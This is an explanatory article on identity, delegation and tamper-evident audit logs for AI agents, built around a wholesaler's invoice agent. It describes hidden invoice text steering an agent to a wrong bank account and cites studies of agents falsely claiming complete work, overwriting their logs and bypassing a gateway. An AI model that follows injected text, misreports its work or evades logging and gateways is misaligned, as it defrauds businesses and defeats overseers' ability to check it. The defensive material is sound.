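Having the agent log in as the employee, Barrow, is the quickest option to set up, and the agent at least can't reach anything Barrow can't. But the log entry for a change the agent makes is identical to one for a change Barrow makes. Barrow could truthfully deny having made a change, or falsely blame the agent, and the company would struggle to tell which. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a log also cannot show whether an agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. The agent can also reach everything else Barrow can, most of which has nothing to do with invoices.

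A shared service account distinguishes an AI system's actions from a human's, but not from those of other programs on the account. If a payroll export and a reporting tool also use `svc-finance`, an investigator can't tell from the account name which of the three programs acted. The account also needs enough permissions for all three. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a hurried team puts on an existing account with broad permissions. During a routine to "fix" data, the agent changes suppliers' bank details, and the finance system approves the changes automatically.

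If nobody in particular is directing an agent, giving it its own identity is enough to attribute its actions. But an agent that takes requests can still be a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If someone with no right to edit the supplier register asks the agent to do it, and the agent complies, the log will record an authorized agent making a permitted change.

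Having an agent act on behalf of a named person closes this gap if the company also requires both the agent and the person to have the permission. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends this in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). He says the choice of identity depends on whether the agent does a job for the business or a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works across all customers and runs as itself, while an agent that prepares infrastructure changes for an engineer carries the engineer's identity as well as its own. He rules out borrowed logins for both kinds of agent.

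This is a good rule, but both parts of it can apply to the same agent. South and colleagues note that an agent may alternate between working independently and acting for a user. The invoice agent would do so if it ran on a schedule overnight and on request during the day. It should carry Barrow's name only when Barrow has asked for something. Filling the field with a default name for the overnight runs would put false evidence in the log.

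### How one token names two parties

An existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), makes it possible to put both names on a request. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in 2020. It lets a program exchange one token for another that suits its next step. *Agent Identity Security*, a post by the authorization company Permit.io, notes that standards like this one fit the problem well, although they weren't designed for AI agents.

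1. **The clerk's token.** Barrow signs in and opens the agent. The identity provider issues a token that identifies Barrow. The standard's name for it is the subject token.
2. **The agent's token.** The agent software proves its own identity and gets a token for `invoice-agent`. This is the actor token.
3. **The request.** The agent software sends both tokens to the identity provider. It also names the system it wants to reach, here the supplier register, and the permissions it wants there.
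4. **The check.** The identity provider confirms that both tokens are genuine and decides whether this agent may act for this person. Barrow's token can contain a field, `may_act`, that names who may do so. Otherwise the company's own policy decides.
5. **The new token.** The identity provider issues a token that works only at the supplier register and expires after, say, five minutes.
6. **The call.** The agent software attaches the new token to its request. The register checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, makes the change and writes the log entry.

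The main fields of the new token would look like this:

```json
{
  "aud": "supplier-register",
  "scope": "suppliers:write",
  "exp": 1796635140,
  "sub": "t.barrow",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The `aud` (audience) field identifies the system that should accept the token, `scope` gives the permission, and `exp` gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The `sub` (subject) field identifies the person, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent. The identity provider signs the whole token, so the register can detect the change if the agent replaces Barrow's name with a manager's.

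This helps an auditor only if both the token and the receiving system's log name the agent as well as the clerk. The actor token is optional, and without it the identity provider may issue a token that names only Barrow. The agent then impersonates the clerk, as if it had borrowed the password. A vendor can therefore truthfully claim to support token exchange and still produce logs that omit the agent. Even when the token carries both names, older business software may have room for only one user name per log entry and record only `sub`. The wholesaler can test this in a few minutes by having the agent make a harmless change and reading the entry.

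### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the invoice agent passes the job of checking bank details to a second agent, `supplier-checker`. The invoice agent first exchanges its token for one addressed to the checker. The checker then sends that token to the identity provider as the subject token, adds its own as the actor token, and receives a token for the register with these fields:

```json
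{
  "sub": "t.barrow",
  "act": {
    "sub": "supplier-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent making the call, and the inner one names the agent that passed on the work. Barrow remains the subject. A third agent would add another layer. The register can now log that `supplier-checker` made the change for `t.barrow` after `invoice-agent` handed it the work. This is a delegation chain, in which authority passes from a person to an agent and on to further agents and tools. Investigators can follow the chain later if the company keeps it in its records.

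The token's inner layers only record earlier actors. Under RFC 8693, the receiving system must ignore those actors and base its decision on the current actor and the token's main fields. So if the wholesaler wants the checker to have less power when the invoice agent calls it, the wholesaler must apply that limit when the identity provider issues the token. Each exchange can include a request for fewer permissions, but the identity provider is responsible for refusing requests for more. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to make authority shrink reliably as agents pass it along.

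Surapani and colleagues note that real delegation can also branch and merge. If two agents each contribute to a third agent's decision, a single line of nested names can't show both.

Shortcuts lose more than this. If the invoice agent forwards its own token, the register's log will name the wrong agent, and the token can be stolen from one more place, as Thakker warns in Help Net Security. If the checker uses only its own credential, the log won't name Barrow. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, another Permit.io post, calls delegation from a user to a single agent "comparatively manageable", which seems right.

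Uber has built the full version, according to Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise*. It gives its agents cryptographic identities and exchanges tokens at every step, so that the chain of identity runs from the human to the tool. Okta says this took an engineering organisation most companies will never have. Okta sells an alternative, so it has an interest in making the work sound hard, but a wholesaler with three IT staff should still look for a product first. It could also avoid the problem for now by using only one agent.

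### Proving which agent is asking

Token exchange depends on the agent proving that it is `invoice-agent`. A password in a configuration file would be weak proof, because anyone who copied the file could pose as the agent.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving running programs cryptographic identities. SPIRE, software that implements it, checks facts about a program from the outside, such as which machine it runs on and which software package it started from. If these match what an administrator registered, SPIRE issues a certificate that typically lasts about an hour. It renews the certificate automatically, so an AI agent never needs a permanent password.

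The certificate identifies the running program but not the model's goals or instructions. If someone rewrites the invoice agent's instructions without changing anything that SPIRE checks, the agent will get the same certificate as before. *Agent Identity Security* therefore calls this kind of identity necessary but not sufficient.

Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential is useful, but they don't help much if a longer-lived one is stored beside it. Thakker gives the example of a refresh token, which a program can trade for new access tokens. He prefers to tie each token to the machine that requested it, so that a stolen copy fails elsewhere. A company can also keep credentials away from the agent entirely by using a proxy, which relays requests from the agent to its tools and adds the credentials along the way. This works well against theft, but the proxy will also add credentials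 to requests from an agent that hidden text has hijacked. And if all agents share one credential behind the proxy, the log can't show which agent acted, just as with a shared account.

### NIST's advice so far

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) has worked on agent identity since early 2026. Its February concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, consists mostly of questions, including how a company should tie an agent's identity to a human's, whether that identity should stay fixed or change with the task, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The paper proposes building on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and starting with agents inside companies, over which the owner has more control than over outsiders' agents.

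The NCCoE received about 650 responses by email. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said at a conference that respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards, with more favouring extensions of existing ones (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). The NCCoE has decided to cover consumer uses as well. It has published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

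On 27 August, NIST's *Back to the Future* described five mistakes that companies were repeating with agents:

- People share their own credentials with agents, so nobody can establish who carried out a transaction.
- Developers give agents long-lived keys, which work for anyone who finds them and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.
- Companies grant broad access, and an agent looking for a way to reach its goal may use all of it.
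- Agents run on employees' computers under the employees' accounts.
- Companies rely on human approval so often that people click "allow" without reading.

The last item is a warning against treating a clerk's approval as proof of consent. NIST also notes that MCP lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. An agent could use this feature to request a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol warns against using it for sensitive information.

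The post gives no data on how common the five mistakes are. NIST drew them from public comments and conversations with people in the field. They are plausible, though, and an auditor could easily turn at least the first four into checks.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October and sets out ten tenets. Booth wrote it with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update summarises the tenets in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the tenets, every agent should have an accountable identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should step in when the stakes rise. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to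 try. It should also record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident log, where people can detect later changes or deletions, and the agent should not be able to alter that log.

NIST intends the tenets to work together. For instance, preventing a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, separate policies and access decisions that are always the same for the same facts. Companies should apply the tenets according to the risk posed by the agent's actions and by the data and tools it can use.

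NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. Delegation through several agents is probably one area that falls short, since the August post describes its specifications as still developing. The NCCoE plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. FedScoop reports that the centre outlined one demonstration in September, on agents in software development. Until the guide appears, a company can use the tenets to question vendors, but an auditor shouldn't fail a company for not meeting a tenet that no available product meets.

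### A known agent outside its task

Several readers who commented on the August post argued that knowing an agent's identity doesn't answer the most important question. One wrote that a company can know every identity and have only valid authorizations, yet still lose track of whether an agent is acting within the authority it originally received. The agent may switch tools, find another data source or hand work to another agent after somebody has approved it to start. David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies made a similar point in a reply titled "Identity Is Not Authority". At the conference where Galluzzo spoke, the identity company iProov raised the same concern about agents that log in properly without anyone having verified their specific intent.

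The supplier register illustrates the objection. Its entry `invoice-agent for t.barrow` is accurate, the token is genuine, and Barrow and the agent may both have had permission to edit suppliers. But Barrow had asked the agent to process the morning's invoices, and the new account number may have come from hidden text in one of them, which better credentials would not have prevented.

A more detailed token could help somewhat. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request permission for one narrowly described action, such as drafting a payment of £4,180 to supplier 2207, instead of general access to payments. This works if the clerk or ordinary code writes the description. If the model writes it after reading the invoice, whoever wrote the hidden text may be able to influence the permission as well as the action.

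The objection is correct, but it is not a reason to postpone the work on identity, because a company has to know which agent acted, and for whom, before it can ask whether the action belonged to the task. It then needs to limit what even a properly identified agent can do. For bank details, the wholesaler can do this simply by removing the agent's permission to edit the supplier register and having a person telephone the supplier on a known number.

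## What the record should contain

To judge whether an agent kept to its task, an investigator has to compare the request, the agent's permissions and its actions. Ordinary logs usually cover only the actions. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose linked records that would cover all three.

The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and not a standard. It expires in March 2027 unless it is updated, and the field names in its examples are placeholders. A company should therefore borrow the ideas without trying to match the format.

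### Four types of record

- **Interaction records** cover prompts, the model's answers, approvals and refusals, as well as conversations between agents.
- **Action records** cover tool calls and other requests to business systems.
- **Delegation records** show who passed authority to whom, for what purpose and with what limits.
- **Authorization transition records** show each change in permissions, such as a first grant, an extra approval, a narrowing, a withdrawal or an expiry.

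Few companies keep such authorization records today. An employee's permissions may change a few times a year, so a list of current permissions is usually enough. An agent's permissions can change several times within a single run, and by the time anyone investigates, the list will no longer show what the agent was allowed to do when it acted.

### One run of the invoice agent

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent starts each run with permission only to read. It gains permission to draft payments once the clerk, T. Barrow, has confirmed the list of invoices. It leaves the checking of bank details to a second agent, `supplier-checker`. These are the records behind one payment, all with the trace ID `run-1207`:

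| ID | Parent | Time | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-1 | none | 09:11:20 | Interaction | `t.barrow` asks the agent to process the overnight invoices |
| auth-1 | int-1 | 09:11:21 | Authorization | `invoice-agent` may read the mailbox and the supplier register |
| act-1 | int-1 | 09:12:02 | Action | `invoice-agent` opens an invoice from supplier 2207 |
| del-1 | act-1 | 09:12:30 | Delegation | `invoice-agent` lets `supplier-checker` read the register until 09:17 |
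| act-2 | del-1 | 09:12:33 | Action | `supplier-checker` looks up supplier 2207 and finds an account ending 3391 |
| int-2 | act-2 | 09:13:40 | Interaction | The agent lists three invoices and `t.barrow` confirms them |
| auth-2 | int-2 | 09:13:41 | Authorization | `invoice-agent` may now also draft payments |
| act-3 | int-2 | 09:14:05 | Action | `invoice-agent` drafts £4,180 to supplier 2207, account ending 7702 |
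| int-3 | act-3 | 09:31:10 | Interaction | `t.barrow` approves the draft |

In the format of the Internet-Draft, act-3 would look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-3",
  "trace_id": "run-1207",
  "parent_id": "int-2",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-07T09:14:05Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "invoice-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "t.barrow" },
  "action": {
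    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "accounting",
    "operation": "draft_payment"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["t.barrow", "invoice-agent"],
  "authorization": {
    "scope": ["mail:read", "suppliers:read", "payments:draft"],
    "expires_at": "2026-12-07T09:43:41Z"
  }
}
```

The `trace_id` is the same for every record in the run, and the `parent_id` identifies the earlier event that led to this one. The `actor` is whoever made the call, and `on_behalf_of` is the person the call was made for. The `delegation_chain` lists everyone through whom the authority passed. The `authorization` field lists the permissions in force at the time of the call and when they expire.

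A week later, the supplier complains that the money has not arrived. The investigator finds the draft in the accounting system, gets the trace ID from its action record and retrieves the whole run.

**What Barrow asked for.** The investigator follows the parent IDs back from act-3 to int-1. Barrow asked the agent to process the overnight invoices and later confirmed a list. The exact wording of int-2 matters because, if the list showed only suppliers and amounts, Barrow had not agreed to the new account number at that stage.

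To find out what the agent had permission to do, the investigator replays the authorization records in order up to 09:14:05. By then the agent was allowed to draft payments, so the draft was within its permissions. The same draft at 09:12 would have been a breach and a sign that the accounting system wasn't checking permissions properly.

The agent drafted a payment to the account ending 7702, although the register lookup had returned 3391. If the invoice shows 7702, the number probably came from there. The investigator needs the invoice itself to find out whether the agent made a mistake or followed hidden text.

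The format allows only one parent ID, but the list in int-2 covers three invoices and so depends on three lookups. The investigator can find the other lookups through the trace ID but has to work out how they relate. A company could fix this by allowing several parent IDs.

### Fields to add

The sample action record in the Internet-Draft omits the outcome, which SP 800-53 requires in any audit record, and the details of the request. Without these, act-3 would show that the agent drafted a payment but not the amount, the payee or whether the action succeeded. The wholesaler should add at least five fields.

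| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Details | Supplier 2207, £4,180, account ending 7702 | Comparing the request with the invoice and the register |
| Result | Success, draft number 5518 | Finding the matching entry in the accounting system |
| Rule applied | Payment rule 4, version 12, allowed | Explaining why the call went through |
| Versions | Model, agent software and standing instructions | Telling whether the agent changed between two runs |
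| Content reference | Location and fingerprint of the invoice text | Finding what the model had read |

The log should also include calls that the company's systems refused. A refused attempt to read the payroll does no harm, but it may be the earliest sign that something is steering the agent.

### Where to capture the records

Software can record an action inside the agent, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the system that receives the request. These three records can disagree, even without tampering. Suppose the accounting system saves a draft but its reply gets lost. The agent software logs an error and tries again, the gateway logs two requests and one reply, and the accounting system logs two drafts. The accounting system has the correct count, but the agent software's log shows why there are two drafts.

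Kühlewind and Birkholz want the receiving system to record each request as it arrives instead of relying on the agent's report. They treat the agent as untrusted because the auditor is examining its behaviour. An agent's own log is still useful, but it cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. Their design does not help if the receiving system keeps no records or if everyone involved colludes.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Most of the logging methods it describes work inside the agent software, where context is easiest to get. Methods that observe from outside cover more systems but have trouble linking an event to the task that caused it. Only a few methods combine the two. AgentSight, by Zheng and colleagues, works from outside, using the operating system to observe the agent's exchanges with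 the model and its effects on the computer. This approach seems well suited to coding agents, since they may bypass a gateway.

The wholesaler needs the trace ID in both the agent software's records and the accounting system's records to match them reliably. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest carrying the ID in the access token or in the headers of each web request. Older accounting software will probably ignore an ID in either place, but the agent software could write it into the payment's reference field.

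Records with matching IDs can still be misread. Wang and colleagues warn that records in the same format may not mean the same thing. For example, "success" in the agent's log may mean only that a reply came back, while in the accounting system it means that the draft exists.

### OpenTelemetry and its gaps

Many companies will build their agent logs on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides a common way to record what software does. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation, such as a call to a model, with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. Nested spans form a trace. A trace of the invoice run might contain one span for the whole run and, within it, a span for each model request and tool call.

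OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardises the field names. It requires records to include the type of operation and the AI provider. It also calls for the agent's name, ID and version, the conversation ID and the requested model when these are available. It recommends including token counts, which measure how much text the model processed. Prompts and standing instructions are optional, and software omits them by default.

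This information helps engineers find out why an agent is slow or expensive. An auditor also needs to know who the agent worked for, which permissions were in force and what the delegation chain was. The conventions have no required or recommended field for any of these in the spans for creating or invoking an agent. A company can add its own fields, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

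Engineers often save money by sampling traces, or keeping only a fraction of them, which does little harm when they are looking for slow requests. But if the wholesaler kept one trace in ten, it would probably have no record of any particular fraudulent payment. It should turn sampling off for audit records or send them through a separate channel.

The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, says that version 1.37 renamed the field for the AI provider, that version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and that the conventions still had development status in May 2026. A saved search for the old field name would miss newer entries without giving an error. Support for recording content also varies by programming language, according to TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway. Companies can reasonably use the conventions now, but should record which version each agent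 follows.

The research methods in Wang and colleagues' survey have similar gaps. They commonly record inputs, outputs, timing and cost. Fewer record permissions or the agent's reasoning, and messages between agents are recorded inconsistently. This is probably because a program can observe inputs and results directly, but someone has to deliberately attach the permission to the action. One exception is a system by Mishra and colleagues, which intercepts calls at a shared gateway and links each one to its delegation and authorization. The survey covers research papers, so commercial products may do better or worse.

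### How much text to keep

The cost of storage depends heavily on how a company stores the text. An agent normally sends the whole conversation so far with each request to the model, so a log of every request contains the early material many times.

For a rough estimate, assume that the instructions and tool list take up 20 kB and that each tool call adds another 20 kB, half for the request and half for the result. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* gives 10,000 bytes as the default limit for each of these in a transcript, so the assumption is generous for most calls. A run with *n* tool calls needs *n* + 1 model requests, and their total size is

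20 × (1 + 2 + … + (*n* + 1)) = 10(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) kB.

For the invoice agent's 13 calls, this comes to 2,100 kB, compared with 280 kB if the company stores each piece of text once. The wholesaler makes about 12,000 payments a year, or 4,000 runs at three invoices each. The table compares the wholesaler with a company whose 500 developers each run ten coding sessions a day, 250 days a year, with 100 tool calls per session. Each audit record takes 1 kB, and there are 20 records per invoice run and 110 per coding session.

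| What the company keeps | One invoice run | Invoice agent, one year | 500 developers, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit records without text | 20 kB | 80 MB | 140 GB |
| Audit records and each text once | 300 kB | 1.2 GB | 2.7 TB |
| Audit records and every model request in full | 2.1 MB | 8.5 GB | 129 TB |

The largest figure is probably too high, because agents often shorten their history during long sessions. The wholesaler could keep everything on a memory stick, so storage costs don't justify discarding text. The software company should store each piece of text once and have its records refer to that copy.

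The better argument for keeping less is that the text is sensitive. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that prompts do not belong in a general audit log because every administrator could read them, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect company secrets from them. A fuller log can also be a burden in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) passes on a warning from the law firm Redgrave that opponents might demand any file an assistant opened, even briefly.

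An investigator who has only metadata, such as times, names and amounts, cannot tell whether an invoice contained hidden instructions. There are two compromises between full text and metadata, but both have drawbacks.

A record can hold a hash of a text, a short fingerprint calculated from it, instead of the text itself. Anyone who has the text can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend putting hashes of tool results in the action records and storing the content elsewhere. This works well as long as somebody keeps the content, because nobody can reconstruct a deleted invoice from its hash. A plain hash protects short values badly, because a computer can quickly try all 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, for example. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this.

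The other compromise is redaction, which means removing sensitive parts before storage. But if the software replaces every account number with asterisks, nobody can see that the number on the invoice differed from the one in the register. Replacing each number with its own code throughout the record would be better, because different numbers would still look different.

For the invoice agent, it seems best to keep both the records and the full text for at least a year. The text should go in a separate store that few people can open, with a log of who opens it. The company has to keep the invoices for tax purposes anyway, so the extra exposure is small. It should keep both the original file and the text the agent software extracted from it, since white text on a white background is visible only in the extracted version. Staff conversations with a chat assistant are more personal, so a shorter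 period may be right, subject to privacy law.

### Whether stated reasoning is evidence

Agents often write down a reason before they act. The invoice agent's log might include the sentence "The supplier has changed banks, so I will use the new account." This is good evidence that the model wrote the sentence, but weak evidence of why it chose the account. The stated reason is itself model output and may omit some of what influenced the next step. Hidden instructions in an invoice could even determine which reason the model gives.

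The log may not contain the original reasoning. Anthropic's transcripts leave out thinking blocks, the working text that a model produces before its answer. Some analysis tools fill such gaps afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe one, Watson, which reconstructs likely reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. They point out that this reasoning is inferred, and a company should label it clearly so that nobody mistakes it for something the agent wrote.

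Stated reasoning is still worth keeping, because an investigator can check it against the other records. If the agent wrote that it had compared the account number with the register, but no lookup appears in the register's log, the statement is false. The sentence about changing banks would also give the investigator a reason to look for the source of that idea, which may be the invoice.

An experiment can provide better evidence of the cause. The investigator could run the same model on the invoice 20 times with the hidden text and 20 times without it, using a test copy of the accounting system. If the agent chose the wrong account 18 times with the text and never without it, the text very probably caused the error, whatever reason the agent gave. The experiment requires the exact input and the same model version, which is another reason to record both.

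### What vendors provide

A company that buys a finished product gets whatever records its vendor chose to keep.

Microsoft's compliance product, Purview, automatically records the activity of its AI assistant, Copilot, for companies that have auditing switched on. Microsoft lists fields for the user, the time, the application, the agent and its version, the model, and each file or email that Copilot opened. For each file or email, the record can show whether Copilot read or changed it, its sensitivity label, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in it. The prompt injection field would be very useful to an investigator, although it can only show attacks that Microsoft's detector recognised.

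The audit record identifies prompts and answers by ID but has no field for their text, which Microsoft displays in a separate part of Purview. For agents built with Copilot Studio, its tool for making custom agents, Microsoft says only that the system "attempts to retrieve the chat text". Records of other companies' AI products cost extra, and Purview keeps them for 180 days, while PCI DSS requires companies to keep payment card logs for a year.

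Anthropic's Compliance API lets a customer's own software fetch records. The sample entry for a new chat in the document *Compliance API* contains the time, the user's email and network address, and the chat's ID. The activity feed that holds such entries goes back up to six years but contains no prompts or answers. It starts only when the customer turns it on, and Anthropic cannot recover earlier activity.

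Customers on the Enterprise plan can separately retrieve chats and transcripts of agent sessions, including tool calls and their results. These transcripts omit PDFs and images, so an investigator would need to get the original invoice elsewhere. The default limit of 10,000 bytes could cut off hidden text near the end of a long document, though customers can request up to about 1 MiB. If a user deletes a chat, its text cannot be recovered, so a company that may need the text should export it regularly.

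How the wholesaler connects to the model matters even more. If its invoice agent uses Anthropic's model through an ordinary API key, as custom software usually does, the Compliance API provides no message content. It also leaves out coding sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. The wholesaler has to keep its own record of these conversations.

In December 2025, OpenAI moved its compliance interface for ChatGPT into a broader logging platform. Customers can export log files that OpenAI describes as immutable, usually within minutes of the events. The company also added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and the use of Codex, its coding agent.

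These products use different formats, which makes it hard to follow a task from one vendor's agent to another's. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for messages and tool calls. Kühlewind and Birkholz name this format as the leading candidate for their interaction records, but it is also only a draft, so for now a company that wants one format has to translate the records itself.

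### Copilot's missing file records

Vendors' logs can also be incomplete without the customer knowing. In July 2025, Zack Korman, then chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file that was then missing from the audit record. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that this happened when users worded their requests in a certain way. An employee could cause the omission on purpose, but Korman found it by accident, so ordinary use had probably left gaps in some companies' logs.

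By Korman's account, Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It declined to list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because customers did not need to take any action, and it told him that it had no plans to inform them. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had already described the problem at a security conference in August 2024.

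The fix seems to work. When Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test in August 2025, the new audit record named the files. But the fix does not restore missing entries, so if a log from before 18 August 2025 has no entry for a confidential file, that does not prove nobody read it. Microsoft should have told customers about the flaw, because those who didn't know about it had no reason to doubt their older logs.

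The flaw did not let anyone open files they couldn't already open, but it mattered because the log held only one record of each access. When Copilot reads a file, the audit log shows a Copilot interaction instead of the usual file access entry, so no second entry revealed the omission. Korman thinks it is right not to log the access as if the user had opened the file directly. That seems correct, but the file system could still keep its own record, naming Copilot as the actor and the employee it was acting for.

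Another gap soon followed. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found that Microsoft was not logging four kinds of change to agents in August and September 2025. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off its conversation log, shared it or published a new version without leaving the record described in the documentation. Microsoft fixed all four by October, but Knowles later found that two were again not being logged reliably. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

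Knowles found the gap by making each change, waiting 24 hours for the logs to arrive and then searching for the entries that should appear according to Microsoft's documentation. The wholesaler can run a similar test every month, such as having the agent open a known invoice and draft a one-penny payment to a test supplier, and then look for each expected record. It should vary the wording of the requests, because the Copilot flaw depended on wording and a fixed test might have missed it. It should also regularly check that every draft in the accounting system has a matching action record from the agent software.

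## Making the record trustworthy

Comparing drafts with action records works only if the records are reliable, which depends on who writes them and who can change them later. An agent should not write or change these records.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An agent usually ends a task with a short report to the user. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate these reports are by giving 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and comparing each report with the log of the agent's tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every assigned file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. Of these runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. Most of these reports claimed a complete review outright, and the rest did not mention the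 unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file.

The problem also occurs in real work. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 reports from developers' sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, an agent said it had fixed a database error, but its new code discarded every command it was meant to run. The developer found out by restarting the server and seeing the same error.

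Agents' reports also omit many actions. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), they mentioned only about one action in eleven. This is partly to be expected of a summary, but it makes the report a poor substitute for a log.

An auditor should not accept an invoice agent's report of "all invoices processed" as evidence that the agent processed them. This applies even though an invoice agent has less to misreport than a coding agent, and so may well have a lower error rate.

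### Logs that an agent can overwrite

The tool-call log is better evidence because ordinary software writes it, not the model. But it is often stored where the agent can change it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the agents it examined keep a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. The researchers attacked four open-source agents through their message channels and tampered with the logs of three, including IronClaw, which its developers designed for security.

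Operating systems solved much of this problem long ago. On Linux, for example, an administrator can mark a log file as append-only, so programs can add lines but not change existing ones. But an agent running with administrator rights could remove the mark.

The four agents are general assistants that people install on their own machines, so the result doesn't show how common the fault is in business products. But a company can easily check whether its agent's account has permission to change the agent's log.

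Sending each record to another machine immediately is safer. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a design in which agents can send events to an isolated log but cannot read or change existing entries. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts both the log and the gateway on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. But when Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools still switched on, the model bypassed the gateway by using those tools for the sensitive action.

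### Hash chains

A separate machine protects the log from the agent, but not from the people who administer that machine. A hash chain makes their changes detectable. The recorder stores a hash with each entry, calculated from the entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Even a tiny change to an entry produces a completely different hash.

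Suppose an administrator at the wholesaler tries to hide the payment to the wrong account by changing 7702 to 3391 in the third entry below. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| i | Entry | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `supplier-checker` finds account ending 3391 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | `t.barrow` confirms the list | 7be0 | 7be0 |
| 3 | `invoice-agent` drafts £4,180 to account ending 7702 (changed to 3391) | 19d5 | c832 |
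| 4 | `t.barrow` approves the draft | e06f | 5b1a |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets c832 for the third entry instead of the stored 19d5. If the administrator also replaces 19d5 with c832, the fourth hash no longer matches, because the recorder calculated it from 19d5. The administrator would have to replace every later hash as well.

Someone who controls the whole log can easily rebuild the chain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured about 48 microseconds to record an event in a hash chain. At that speed, the administrator could rebuild the wholesaler's 80,000 records for a year in about four seconds, and the new chain would be internally consistent.

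Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested what a hash chain detects on its own. It detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed them at the last entry, because there is no later hash to check that entry against. It never detected a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows them to different people.

The company therefore needs to store the latest hash somewhere the administrator cannot reach. The wholesaler could email it to its outside accountants every evening. If the administrator later rewrote an entry from last month, the rebuilt chain would no longer match the hashes the accountants had received. A change to one of the day's entries before that evening's email would still go unnoticed, so sending hashes more often leaves less time for tampering.

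A hash chain can also be compatible with rules on deleting data. Kodathala's system encrypts the sensitive content and can later erase that content while leaving the entry in place, so the chain stays intact.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is an inconvenient way to prove a single entry to an outsider who has only the latest hash, because the outsider needs every later entry to recalculate the chain. Proving the first of a million 1 kB entries requires sending about 1 GB of records, most of which concern other parties.

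A Merkle tree avoids this. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, called the root, remains. The company stores the root elsewhere, as it would the latest hash of a chain.

Suppose the wholesaler wants to prove that a log of eight entries contains entry 3. It hands over entry 3 and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The outsider hashes entry 3, combines the result with each supplied hash in turn, and checks that the final result equals the lodged root. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof.

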